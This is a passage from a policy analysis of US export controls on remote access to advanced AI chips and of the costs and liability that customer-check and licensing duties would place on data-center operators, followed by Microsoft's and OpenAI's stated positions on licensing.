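A low limit makes sense if the aim is to restrict how much computing power China's AI industry gets from abroad. A few hundred chips can serve a chatbot, adapt an existing model or run experiments, and many small contracts could add up to a lot of capacity. It makes less sense as a sign of danger. A safety regulator with this threshold would have to deal with hundreds of ordinary customers for each one that could train a frontier model. (It would do better at catching specialized biological models, which need far less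 compute.)

The limit applies to capacity rather than total FLOP, so an operator can check a contract against it before providing any chips. But a customer who uses 800 H100s for a weekend appears to count the same as one who uses them for a year.

### Capacity spread over several sites

Operators can't avoid the limit just by dividing a customer's chips among several buildings, because BIS adds together "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads as a single system. Morrison Foerster says that digital links count as well as physical ones, and suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power they sell to covered companies from the rest.

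The total includes everything that covered companies can use at a data center or group of linked data centers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If that is right, two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would together exceed the limit. But one Chinese customer that rented 700 H100s from each of two unconnected companies might not, even though it would have more chips.

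That is the reverse of what a regulator trying to catch split training runs would want, since it would need the total each customer gets from all of its suppliers. BIS may still consider the two sites linked if the customer connects them itself to train one model. The definition seems to have been written for networks that operators build, so this is one detail that comments could clarify.

### What suppliers and operators have to find out

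Exporters need a license only if they have "knowledge" of the restricted use, but in export law that includes being aware of a high probability. The rule also makes it risky not to ask. A company selling chips to a foreign data center should now do roughly the following:

1. Get information about the data center's own KYC checks, including whether people or companies in listed countries own or control any of its customers, directly or indirectly.
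2. Work out whether covered companies have, or will have, access to more than 12 million TPP there or at linked sites.
3. Resolve any warning signs before shipping, and apply for a license if the answer is yes.
4. Tell the buyer that it needs permission if it later starts to provide restricted access, and that it must follow BIS's KYC guidance.
5. Keep the records in case BIS asks for them.

If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about the restricted use. The exporter must then resolve the doubt, get a license or give up the sale. Under an ordinary knowledge test, an exporter can protect itself by learning as little as possible. Under this presumption, the exporter can lose the sale and the data center can lose the chips if they know too little, so both have a reason to find out who the data center's customers are.

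The presumption could also hurt honest operators. Privacy law or contracts might prevent a European cloud company from sharing its customer list, and a supplier would then have to treat the missing list as a warning sign. BIS could reduce this problem by accepting a certificate from an independent auditor who had seen the list.

Suppliers also have to consider whom their customers serve. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS explains that the rule covers access by a company outside the listed countries if that company trains models for a covered company, helps train them, or supplies models to it. For example, a German engineering firm might rent 5,000 H100s in Portugal to train a model under contract for a client in Shanghai. The arrangement needs a license if the exporter has reason to know about the client.

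This goes further than any of the KYC schemes described earlier, and it may go too far. If a French developer trains a general-purpose model in Portugal and sells access to thousands of businesses, some of them could easily be Chinese. Read literally, "providing" models to a Chinese company could include those sales. BIS probably had custom work in mind, but a cautious supplier might not want to take the risk.

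### When the use changes after delivery

Section 744.24 treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a transfer that needs its own license, even if nobody moves or sells the chips. If the rule covered only shipments, a data center could easily avoid it by buying chips for a Norwegian customer and renting them to a Chinese one a few months later.

The requirement makes the operator responsible as well as its supplier. WilmerHale says it extends to anyone who possesses the hardware, including a data center that played no part in importing it. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed can come under the rule when their use changes. Foreign companies can't avoid the rule by building the chips into their own products, because BIS has ruled out the exemption that export rules often give foreign products with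 only a small share of American content.

In these cases the rule works like a data-center license for one class of customer. The operator must get a license from BIS before hosting those customers but can serve everyone else without one. If it hosts them without a license, it risks penalties and the loss of its chip supply. For a neocloud that depends on regular deliveries of new Nvidia chips, losing that supply could be almost as serious as losing a license to operate.

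The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States. Chips that stay in the country have not been exported, and BIS defines a transfer as a change of use within a foreign country. As worded, section 744.24 would therefore not apply if a Chinese company rented 29,000 H100s in Texas, though other restrictions, such as sanctions, might still prevent the rental. An American operator could also identify and cut off such a customer more easily than a foreign operator could, but the gap is still strange in a policy meant to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips.

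### The exemption for recommender systems

Covered companies can use more than 12 million TPP without a license if they use it only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content to users, as TikTok's video feed does. The exemption excludes systems that generate new content, such as chatbots and image generators. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS.

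This is the main part of the rule that depends on what the chips do. It also brings back a harder version of the problem of classifying workloads. Companies also train recommender systems, sometimes on large clusters, and nobody has shown that power and memory readings can reliably distinguish training a recommender system from training a chatbot.

The word "exclusively" makes the check even harder. ByteDance develops chatbots as well as recommendation software. If it used a qualifying cluster for recommendations on weekdays and chatbot training on weekends, it would lose the exemption. The operator might notice the change in its usage records but would have to ask ByteDance what the weekend jobs were.

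### The February deadline and the five-country rule

Data centers that were already providing "significant" computing power to covered companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they may "face future export restrictions". BIS didn't define "significant" separately, though WilmerHale thinks it probably means more than 12 million TPP. Shipments already on their way when BIS published the rule had 30 days to arrive under the old terms if they met certain conditions.

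An operator that is refused a license will have to end a contract that was legal, or at least seemed legal, when signed. The deadline gives the operator some time to find another customer. But the deadline falls only 29 days after comments close on January 19, so operators may have to apply before they know whether BIS will change the threshold or the way it adds up linked sites.

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips and servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the recipient plans to do with them. BIS considers these countries likely places for smugglers to divert chips, and it can add more countries to the list. Holland & Knight reports a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved companies.

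Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need this license for the five countries, provided the supplier sends BIS detailed monthly reports. A Malaysian company therefore needs this license to equip a data center in Johor, while Microsoft can equip one there without it if the supplier files the reports. The exclusion doesn't extend to section 744.24, so Microsoft would still need a license to rent 1,000 of those H100s to Tencent.

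The rule also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. According to Holland & Knight, it ended the validated end-user program for data centers. So the American government no longer has a system for approving foreign data centers in advance, even though they now need approval for more reasons.

### Does BIS have the power to do this?

BIS told cloud companies in January 2009, and again in 2014, that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that the cloud company was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The chips stayed where they were, and the customer received only the results of its calculations.

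In October 2023 BIS began to require a license for advanced chips sent anywhere in the world "for an entity" based in China or another listed country. A Mondaq commentary from the time said similar wording was meant to stop Chinese companies from buying through foreign subsidiaries. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University seems to have assumed that renting remained legal. Its *Comment on advanced computing chips rule* advised BIS not to introduce controls on American companies that rented computing power to Chinese ones.

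BIS now says that the 2023 wording already covered much of this activity. In its view, chips were "for" a Chinese company if that company bought them indirectly or had remote use of more than half of a data center's computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "significant but contestable".

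The older control, as BIS interprets it, can apply even below the new limit. A Chinese company using 400 of the 600 H100s in a small data center would have only about 6.3 million TPP, but it would be the main user. In a data center with 100,000 H100s, a Chinese company could have used 40,000 without passing the 50% mark, but using 758 is now enough to trigger section 744.24.

I think the legal case is much stronger for some parts of the rule than for others. BIS has long required licenses based on how a buyer will use American goods, such as in a missile program. Requiring a license for new chips going to a data center with large Chinese customers fits that practice, even if the real target is the data center's rental business. The part covering changes of use is more debatable. Export law already defines a transfer within a country to include a change in an item's use or user, which helps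 BIS. But an operator could argue that the chips were always used for rental, and that a new customer doesn't change that use.

The 90-day deadline seems to have a weaker legal basis. An operator that acquired its chips lawfully and still serves the same customers has arguably not exported or transferred anything since the rule took effect. WilmerHale points out that BIS doesn't identify the prohibition that the license would lift. That may be why the stated penalty for missing the deadline is restrictions on future exports, which BIS clearly has the power to impose.

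The claim about past conduct seems weakest. A company accused of violating the 2023 wording could say it relied on the agency's own advice from 2009 and 2014. BIS could reply that its general advice on cloud computing never overrode a later rule written specifically for AI chips. But BIS took three years to say that the later rule covered remote users, which suggests that the wording was not plain.

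### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer authority by extending export controls to cases where a foreign person uses controlled items over a network connection, such as a cloud service. Under the definition in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*, the bill could presumably reach a Chinese customer using chips in Texas as well as in Norway, because it would cover the access itself.

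The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill from December 2025. The Senate had not passed the House bill by November 17 (ABP Live, *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*). Congress plans to adjourn before Christmas (Holland & Knight, *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next*, 2026). The bill will lapse if the Senate doesn't act by the end of this Congress.

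BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the new authority. WilmerHale considers this a notable problem for a rule that claims similar authority without the bill. Anyone challenging the rule in court would probably make the same argument. The argument isn't conclusive, because Congress often passes laws to clarify a power an agency already has, and judges are wary of drawing conclusions from a bill that didn't pass.

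A company that wants to challenge the rule faces other obstacles. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, on which BIS relies, exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary process for challenging an agency's rules, so the company would probably have to argue that BIS had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, or wait until BIS tried to penalize it. It would also be suing the agency that decides its license applications. This makes the comment period more important than usual, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies use it to question the threshold and the treatment of linked sites.

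Another bill addresses companies' uncertainty about what they may tell the government. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Gottheimer said it would give them "the legal clarity they need".

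### How far this machinery would work for safety

Section 744.24 contains much of what a safety license would need: identity checks that extend to the parent company, a limit that operators can calculate, a rule for linked sites, and a duty to get permission when the use changes. But it would cover very different cases from a safety license. The table compares it with a hypothetical safety rule that requires a license for any training run above 10^26 FLOP, in any country.

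| Case | License under section 744.24? | License under the safety rule? |
|---|---|---|
| An American developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP on 29,000 H100s in Ohio, and goes slightly over | No | Yes |
| A Chinese-owned company does the same in Texas | No | Yes |
| A British developer does the same in Portugal, for its own use in Britain | No | Yes |
| A Chinese-owned company serves a chatbot from 800 H100s in Norway | Yes | No |
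| A Chinese-owned retailer uses 5,000 H100s in Portugal only to recommend products | No, if the exporter reports it | No |
| A German firm trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP in Portugal for a Chinese client | Yes, if the exporter or operator has reason to know | Yes |

The two rules give the same result in only two of the six cases. The export rule depends almost entirely on who benefits from the computing power, so it doesn't cover a dangerous run by an American or British developer but does cover a harmless chatbot. Changing the threshold wouldn't fix this. A safety regulator would also need to know whether the customer was training a model, how much compute the run would use and whether the developer had a license for it, none of which BIS requires operators to collect.

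BIS could in principle attach such conditions to the licenses it grants, for example by requiring a Chinese customer to report large training runs. It has already made KYC checks a condition of selling chips to China. But it could impose these conditions only on companies that need an export license. The most powerful models come mostly from American companies that train in the United States, and covering those companies would take a new statute.

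The presumption of knowledge may be the most useful part of the export controls for a safety law to copy. If an operator had to assume that an unexplained run on 29,000 chips was unlicensed training until the customer showed otherwise, a dishonest customer could no longer get the chips by saying very little. The regulator would need to limit the presumption to very large orders, because applying it to every customer with 758 H100s would burden thousands of people who will never train a frontier model.

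The rule has been in force for only weeks and faces its first big test in February, so it is too early to know how well this works in practice. BIS created a system of preapproval in 2024, expanded it in January 2025, stopped enforcing the expanded version four months later, and replaced the system in 2026 with a rule that has an uncertain legal basis. An operator that signs a 20-year lease can't easily adapt to rules that change every year. A safety license would have a better chance of lasting if Congress wrote the main duties and the regulator's powers into law and let the agency adjust the threshold.

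## What the duties cost infrastructure firms

Foreign data centers that use American chips already pay for customer checks, new contracts and legal advice because of export controls. A data-center license would also give operators work that the state or the developer would otherwise do, and add some costs that nobody bears today.

| Burden on the operator | Who would otherwise bear it | What drives the cost |
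|---|---|---|
| Staff and systems for customer checks | The state | The number of customers and the depth of each check |
| Monitoring equipment | The state | New sensors, and staff to follow up false alarms |
| Security upgrades | The developer, which owns the model | The skill of the thieves they must keep out |
| Liability for a customer's conduct | The developer | The size of the penalties |
| Rewritten contracts | Nobody | Long leases that neither side can cancel |
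| Customers who leave or whom the operator drops | Nobody | Whether someone else wants the chips |

The most detailed cost figures are for customer checks and come from the Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers.

### The government's estimate

Commerce divided the work into seven tasks and published its assumptions in the Federal Register (2024). These are the costs for one provider:

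| Task | Low estimate | High estimate | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and understand the rule | $1,806 | $1,806 | Once |
| Develop an identification program | $9,440 | $9,440 | Once |
| Explain the rule to foreign resellers | $15,730 | $15,730 | Once |
| Check new accounts | $3,894 | $38,940 | Yearly |
| Update the program | $4,872 | $39,624 | Yearly |
| Certify compliance | $1,729 | $3,617 | Yearly |
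| Process reports on resellers and AI training | $4,084 | $11,000 | Yearly |

A provider that carried out all seven duties would pay between $42,000 and $120,000 in the first year, and between $15,000 and $93,000 a year after that. The national total ranges from $270,672 to $171.7 million a year. The low figure is for a rule that affects 25 companies, a fifth of which already have a suitable program. The high figure is for 1,837 companies, none of which has one. Most of this 600-fold range comes from not knowing how many companies the rule would cover.

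Commerce expected each provider to open 100 to 1,000 covered accounts a year and to spend 20 minutes and $39 on each. It also allowed 20 minutes for each report of a foreign customer training a large AI model. That seems enough time to fill in a form, but not to find out whether the customer's work was a large training run.

Commerce's cost estimate omits monitoring equipment, stronger security and lost business. It also omits what foreign resellers would spend on their own programs, because only their American suppliers knew how many resellers there were. Commerce lacked the data to put a dollar value on the rule's benefits, so its figures can't show whether the rule would have been worth the cost.

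The government expected to spend $409,200 reviewing 500 notifications. But the inputs it lists (two staff for ten hours each per notification, at $102.30 an hour) come to about $1 million, which is still less than 1% of the high estimate of industry's costs.

### The industry's reply

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition, 2024) told Commerce that these numbers were far too low. One of its members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a program. Sign-up systems built to take payments would have to check identity documents, and the company would need secure storage for the personal data it collected.

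The coalition also expected many more checks than Commerce did. A provider can't tell which customers are foreign until it has verified them, so a cautious provider would verify everyone. If the rule covered web hosting, as the coalition feared, each new website could require a check.

These estimates come from companies that opposed the rule, and the $1 million figure comes from a single member. But the objection about the number of checks is sound. How many checks a company has to do matters much more than the cost of each one, and the 2024 proposal covered every account, including free trials. Egan and Heim expected their own scheme to cost little because it would affect only a few customers of a few large companies.

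Less information is available about the cost of later rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave no cost figure when it announced its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips.

### What customer checks cost banks

The coalition's main evidence was a 2022 global survey of banks by Fenergo, which sells software for customer checks. A KYC review cost a bank $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. Of the banks surveyed, 97% had between 500 and 3,000 full-time employees working on KYC, and most carried out 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month. Those ranges imply that a typical bank spends $12 million to $216 million a year on reviews.

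If Commerce's 1,837 providers each did 1,000 reviews at the highest bank price, they would spend $8.3 billion a year, compared with Commerce's estimate of $71.5 million. The $8.3 billion figure is probably too high, since a bank examining a company with complicated finances does more work than a cloud provider verifying someone who wants to host a blog.

A license limited to frontier-scale customers would require far fewer reviews. Suppose 50 operators each review 20 such customers a year. At $4,500 each, the reviews would cost $4.5 million nationwide. The 100-day run on 29,000 chips from the earlier examples would bring one operator about $139 million in rent. Even if frontier reviews cost ten times as much as the most expensive bank reviews, the national total would be less than a third of that rent.

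Operators would lack some of the banks' economies of scale. A bank can spread the cost of its software over tens of thousands of reviews a year, while a $1 million system used for 20 customers would cost $50,000 per customer. An operator with so few customers would do better to check them by hand or hire an outside firm, as Nscale did with ByteDance.

Delay could cost operators more than the customer review itself. If 10,000 chips sat idle for 31 days while an operator checked its customer, the lost rent would be about $15 million at $2 per chip-hour. Operators can mostly avoid this loss by checking customers during contract negotiations.

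### What banks get for the money

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for international controls on AI training, calls KYC for computing power "a natural extension of its success in finance". But the banking figures above measure only effort, and a regulator would also want to know what the checks achieve.

American banks file millions of suspicious-activity reports every year, and bankers have long complained that investigators follow up very few of them. By most estimates, authorities recover a very small share of laundered money. This doesn't prove that the checks fail, because they may deter some criminals from using banks, and deterred crimes are hard to count. But the system's costs are too high and its results too uncertain to call it a success.

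Part of the problem is that banks have good reason to report too much, because an unnecessary report takes some staff time while a missing one can lead to a large fine. An operator would face the same incentive if the law punished only missing reports. In the earlier example, a classifier checking 1,000 jobs flagged 40, 30 of them wrongly. If each flag took a lawyer ten hours at Commerce's rate of $157 an hour, the operator would spend about $63,000, three-quarters of it on investigating customers who had told the truth.

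A small number of customers would make these reports easier for a regulator to handle. If the 50 operators above sent 1,000 reports a year in total, and each report took officials 20 hours, as Commerce assumed for its notifications, about ten full-time staff could examine them all. The staff could also tell operators which reports had been useful, to help them write better ones.

Computing power is easier to track than money in other ways too. A customer can't transfer chip-hours from one data center to another, whereas criminals can split money among thousands of accounts, move it abroad in seconds or turn it into cash. Data center operators also meter every hour for billing. Few companies can supply 29,000 linked chips, so a customer that fails a check has far fewer places to go than someone looking for a bank account.

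Banks can recognize a violation more easily than data center and cloud operators can, because payments reveal more than chip-hours do. Money-laundering rules are therefore better evidence about the cost of identifying customers than about whether operators could detect dangerous training.

The year before the 2024 proposal, a committee that advises the president on telecommunications security concluded that identity checks on foreign customers would be unlikely to reduce hackers' abuse of American servers, and it expected the checks to expand the market for stolen and fake identities. That conclusion applies to hackers, who need only a small server for a short time. Someone using a stolen identity to rent 29,000 chips would also need $139 million and would have to deceive a sales team.

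### Liability and contracts

The penalties for hosting the wrong customer can be far larger than the cost of checking. The 2024 proposal would have allowed civil penalties of $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Willful violations could have led to criminal fines of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. Export law has a similar civil maximum of about $370,000 or twice the value of the violation, according to a Mondaq article written before the November 2026 rule.

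Twice the rent on the 100-day run would be $278 million. If an operator thought it had a 1% chance of having to pay that, its expected loss would be $2.8 million, more than 600 times the price of the most expensive bank review. A sensible operator would therefore spend a lot to reduce its doubts about a large customer, or turn the customer away.

Mondaq says most export controls impose strict liability, so a company can break them without knowing it. Section 744.24 of the export rules, which covers remote access, is milder because liability depends on what a company knows or has reason to know. Mondaq also warns that data centers may be liable for banned chips or users even when they only house tenants' equipment. Such a company would take on much of the risk for little of the profit, since it earns rent on the building, and it has few records of what happens inside the machines.

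Existing contracts make compliance harder. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that operators may need to know who their customers' customers are, but their contracts may not entitle them to this information or protect them if they act on it. The law firm advises companies to settle who is responsible for licenses and reports, and to work out how much revenue they could lose if service stops.

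An operator would want its contracts to include the right to learn who owns the customer and who will use the chips, permission to suspend service on a regulator's order, and a clause setting out who pays for machines idled by a suspension. A customer with several years left on a lease doesn't have to agree to these terms, and could ask for a lower price in return. A law that took effect only when contracts came up for renewal would spare operators this negotiation, but it could leave some clusters outside the rules for up to 20 years.

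Lenders and suppliers face these problems too. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises anyone who owns, operates, finances or supplies a foreign data center to review its customers for links to restricted countries. Suppliers must also keep records of the data center's own checks, according to the National Law Review. Several companies may therefore pay to investigate the same customer.

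### Customers that operators drop

Banks sometimes close the accounts of a whole group of customers because investigating each one would cost more than the group is worth, a practice called de-risking. It has affected money-transfer companies, charities working in war zones, and small banks in poor countries, many of which had done nothing wrong.

Data centers could do the same for two reasons, the first of which is the cost of the check. If an operator makes a 10% profit on sales and spends $4,500 a year checking each customer, it loses money on anyone who pays less than $45,000 a year, which is the price of renting about 31 chips for a month. A rule that covered small accounts could therefore shut out many university laboratories and start-ups, though a frontier threshold would exempt them.

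The other reason is the penalty, which matters however large the customer is. Suppose a contract is worth V, the operator keeps a share m of it as profit, and the fine for hosting the wrong customer is 2V. The operator expects to lose money if the probability p that the customer is unlawful is high enough:

p × 2V > m × V, so p > m ÷ 2

With a 10% profit margin, the operator would refuse any customer it thought had more than a 5% chance of being unlawful. The cutoff is the same for a customer that rents 758 H100s and one that rents 29,000, because the profit and the fine grow in proportion. In practice, regulators rarely impose the maximum fine and don't catch every violation, so the cutoff would usually be higher, though the threat of the operator losing its chip supply would lower it again.

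Customers that are hard to clear completely, such as a company with investors in Shanghai or a reseller that won't name its clients, would be most at risk of refusal, because an operator may find it simpler to turn down everyone of that kind.

### Customers who leave

Some customers may also leave because they don't want to be watched. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that identity checks would lead people to avoid cloud services, lie about their identity or move to foreign providers. It was especially concerned about people under repressive governments, who have good reasons to hide their names. It also thought companies would object to disclosing who owns them, since many treat that information as a trade secret.

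These concerns apply much more to ordinary internet services than to frontier training. A developer that rents 29,000 chips has already told the operator who it is, and is more likely to worry that detailed usage records will reveal its plans, particularly if the operator also develops AI. Reporting only a few totals, such as chip-hours and an estimate of FLOP, would reveal much less than second-by-second readings from each chip.

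The cost of losing a customer depends on the market. When chips are scarce, the operator can soon rent them to someone else. In a glut, part of the data center might sit unused while the operator keeps repaying its loans.

### Should operators do this work?

The case for giving operators these duties is partly that they already have contracts, bills and technical records that officials would otherwise have to request. They can also cut off a customer at once, while an agency may need days to find the right company and get an order. And because they profit from hosting large training runs, it seems reasonable for them to pay some of the cost of making those runs safe.

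If the party that profits most from a risky activity should pay to control it, the developer should pay most of the bill, not the operator. In the earlier example of a run worth $500 million, the developer earned $300 million and the operator $30 million. The operator is better placed to carry out some of the controls, which is a reason for it to do that work but not necessarily to pay for it.

The argument against these duties is that enforcing the law is a public task. Voters can hold a government responsible for an agency's budget and mistakes, while a cloud company answers mainly to its shareholders. The duties also make operators pay for checks that would otherwise come out of the government's budget, so officials have little reason to ask whether a check is worth doing.

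*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* partly addresses this by having regulators inspect the providers' customer records, usage logs and systems. Inspections would help regulators notice careless checks but wouldn't help a customer that a provider had wrongly refused.

Much of the objection no longer applies if operators only keep records, answer requests and carry out orders, while the regulator investigates suspicious runs. Investigation is the task that needs legal powers and a right of appeal, and the one where operators are most likely to make expensive mistakes.

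### Who finally pays

Operators would try to pass the cost on in their prices. A program that costs $1 million a year, spread over 29,000 chips in constant use, adds about 0.4 cents to each chip-hour, or 0.2% of a $2 price. Spread over 758 chips, it adds 15 cents, or 7.5%. Developers would pass some of this on to their models' users.

Existing customers may not pay any of the cost of the duties at first, because many contracts fix the price for years. If chips are scarce, operators are probably already charging as much as customers will pay, so the cost would come out of their profits. Over time, lower profits would discourage firms from building new data centers, and prices would rise.

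Lawmakers could also have the government bear some of the cost. The government could verify each large customer once and give it a number that every operator accepts, which would avoid repeated checks. It could also buy and maintain any meters it wanted on a cluster's power supply. Under American wiretap law, the government already reimburses telephone companies for reasonable expenses when they help carry out a court order.

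A fee on covered training runs would move the cost to developers. A fee of 0.5% of the rent would raise about $695,000 from the 100-day run. That would pay for about 6,800 hours of work, or more than three inspectors for a year, at the hourly rate Commerce used for its own staff. A developer that owned its cluster would pay no rent, so the law would have to base the fee on chip-hours instead.

### Safe harbors

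A safe harbor from liability for operators that complete a fixed list of checks would cost the government almost nothing. It could save operators more than any subsidy, because liability may be their largest expense.

In 2024, Commerce proposed exempting providers with good security practices from the customer checks. It expected each company to choose whichever was less of a burden, the checks or qualifying for the exemption. It also asked the public which "safe harbor" activities should qualify, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2024). Commerce rejected a complete exemption for small companies because attackers could then use those companies.

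The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted protection for any provider with a reasonable risk-based program, and permission to rely on a customer's own statement about whether it was training a covered model. The coalition argued that providers have no way to monitor what customers run, but Heim and colleagues concluded that operators can probably recognize large jobs from billing and technical records. Both could be right, since most of the coalition's members are small or medium-sized businesses, and their customers' jobs are much harder to tell apart.

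Relying on the customer's word would cost the operator little, but would let a dishonest customer through and give the operator no reason to look further. A better version would protect the operator only while its records matched what the customer said. If they conflicted, the operator would have to report the mismatch to stay protected, but would not have to prove that the customer was training a model.

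Any list of steps also encourages companies to do only what is on the list. The regulator would need to revise the list as customers found ways around it, and give operators enough notice to change their systems. It could withhold protection from operators that knew a customer was lying, even if they had completed the forms carefully.

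## What cloud, chip and AI companies have said since 2023

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition's call for a safe harbor was one of nearly 500 comments on the customer checks that the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed, by the count of Friedman, in *BSA's Commerce comments address reducing costs for IaaS providers*. Cloud, chip and AI companies have also testified to Congress, published policy papers and protested against export rules. Their statements are easy to misread, because a company that supports or opposes "regulation" may be answering any of four questions:

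1. Should developers need a license to train or release powerful models?
2. Should operators need a license to host those models?
3. Should operators have to identify their customers?
4. Should anyone have to report large training runs, and should that be the developer or the operator?

In 2023 Microsoft asked Congress to license data centers, and a year later it complained about the customer checks that the Commerce Department wanted. The two positions are compatible, but either one alone would give a reader the wrong idea of what Microsoft wanted.

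### Microsoft's case for licensing

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, launched the company's blueprint with a talk in Washington in May 2023. According to Microsoft's published transcript, he said the most powerful models belonged in a data center "authorized and licensed itself for precisely this kind of use". He also wanted regulators to issue licenses quickly to avoid slowing innovation.

Smith expected some listeners to suspect that the plan served Microsoft's interests. He acknowledged that Microsoft did "fit in at every layer", but said that start-ups would build models and applications too, and that any company could build and run its own data center. Microsoft would have needed licenses itself, so the plan would have restricted it too, but smaller companies might have found the requirements harder to meet.

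In September 2023 Smith took the idea of licensing data centers to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Its leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, had drafted a framework to license companies that develop high-risk AI and to create an independent body to oversee them. Blumenthal's summary of the framework in the hearing record, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025), didn't mention data centers. In his written testimony, *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (Smith, 2023), Smith endorsed the framework and also called for licensed data centers.

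Smith supported licensing the developers of a small class of frontier models, though he warned that Congress would have to think carefully about the effect on open-source models. When Blumenthal asked whether a license and a new agency would be enough, Smith called licensing "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" and compared it to a driver's license. He didn't want one agency to do everything. He said the Food and Drug Administration, for example, should keep approving drugs and learn to assess the AI involved.

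Smith's testimony was slightly stricter on operators than the blueprint, which had not included customer checks in its tests for granting a license. He listed a know-your-customer (KYC) requirement among the conditions for a license, so a regulator could have rejected an operator that had good security but no way to verify its customers.

Those checks still had a fairly narrow purpose, which was to stop criminals from using finished models. Smith said it "might be appropriate" to require them in high-risk or sensitive cases. In some cases, the duty could also fall on the model's developer or on the company running an application. An operator could have met such a rule without asking much about a developer that rented a cluster for training.

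He suggested that developers might have to give advance notice of large training runs. The testimony left out the blueprint's idea that operators should report heavy use of compute that looked like training. Without reports from operators, a regulator would have had nothing to compare with the developer's account.

These proposals partly suited Microsoft's business. Smith noted that leading cloud companies already used machine learning to look for malicious users, disabled their accounts and screened new accounts for fraud, so a customer-check rule would partly have formalized what Microsoft was already doing. Developers would also have had to use licensed clouds, and Microsoft sells cloud services. But the license would have given a regulator power over one of the company's most important businesses, which suggests that Microsoft wanted more than to look responsible.

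### The Indian, Japanese and British editions

Microsoft then adapted the blueprint for other countries. Its 2023 edition for India kept the whole scheme: licenses for developers and data centers, customer checks in sensitive cases, and possible reports from operators about large training runs. In it, Microsoft also promised to share what it knew about advanced models to help governments set a threshold, to help them define the license requirements, and to support their efforts to enforce them.

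Microsoft's Japanese edition has almost the same text on licensing. It mentions a G7 statement from September 2023 and a conference planned for that October, so it came out around the time of Smith's testimony or shortly afterward. It still includes reports from operators, so Microsoft probably hadn't dropped that idea, even though the testimony omitted it.

The British edition, which seems to date from early 2024, is softer. Its summary chart still has a license for data centers, and AI that controls critical infrastructure would still run only in licensed ones. But elsewhere Microsoft writes of "obligations" for infrastructure operators, and the chapter on governance no longer suggests that operators report training runs. The chapter also proposes putting model licensing and these infrastructure obligations into a voluntary G7 code, which countries would build into their own systems. Until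 they did, a company could ignore the code without losing any legal right to operate.

The change in wording may have had more to do with the audience than with Microsoft's views. The British government had proposed to rely on existing regulators for each sector. Microsoft praised that approach in the same chapter, and a call for a large new licensing agency would have fit awkwardly with it.

Microsoft also had a direct stake in any British rule. In the same edition, it announced £2.5 billion of spending on data centers and more than 20,000 advanced GPUs for the country by 2026. If 20,000 H100-class chips ran as one cluster at 40% of peak speed, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 145 days. A British operator license with that threshold could therefore have covered Microsoft's own machines.

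### Microsoft's objection to the 2024 checks

Microsoft was more critical of the Commerce proposal in comments filed on April 29, 2024. Friedman (2024), in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*, reported that the company wanted to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" and have providers collect less information.

This was an argument about scope. Smith had supported customer checks for sensitive uses of powerful models, while Commerce wanted every foreign account holder verified. A rule limited to frontier training would have affected only a few of Microsoft's customers.

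The filing still shows that endorsing a principle commits a company to little. The blueprint left open who would collect which data, so Microsoft could support customer checks in 2023 without accepting any particular form or cost. When Commerce's draft specified these details, Microsoft asked for less demanding requirements.

### OpenAI's change of position

Sam Altman gave licensing its most prominent endorsement. On May 16, 2023, he told Blumenthal's subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke the licenses of companies that broke safety standards. He also wanted independent audits. He proposed licensing developers, and OpenAI would have been one of the first companies to need a license.

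Six days later Altman and two other OpenAI leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a post on governing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They expected the world eventually to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would inspect and audit any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. They thought tracking compute and energy use could help a lot, but wanted projects below the threshold to be free of licenses and audits.

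The post came close to supporting compute reporting, since somebody would have to supply the figures, but it didn't specify whether that should be the developer, the data center or the power company. It also didn't call for licensing operators. OpenAI rented its computing power from Microsoft at the time, so an operator license would have applied mainly to its supplier.

In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that rules on frontier AI should come from the federal government. That objection was about which level of government should regulate, so it didn't contradict what Altman had said the year before.

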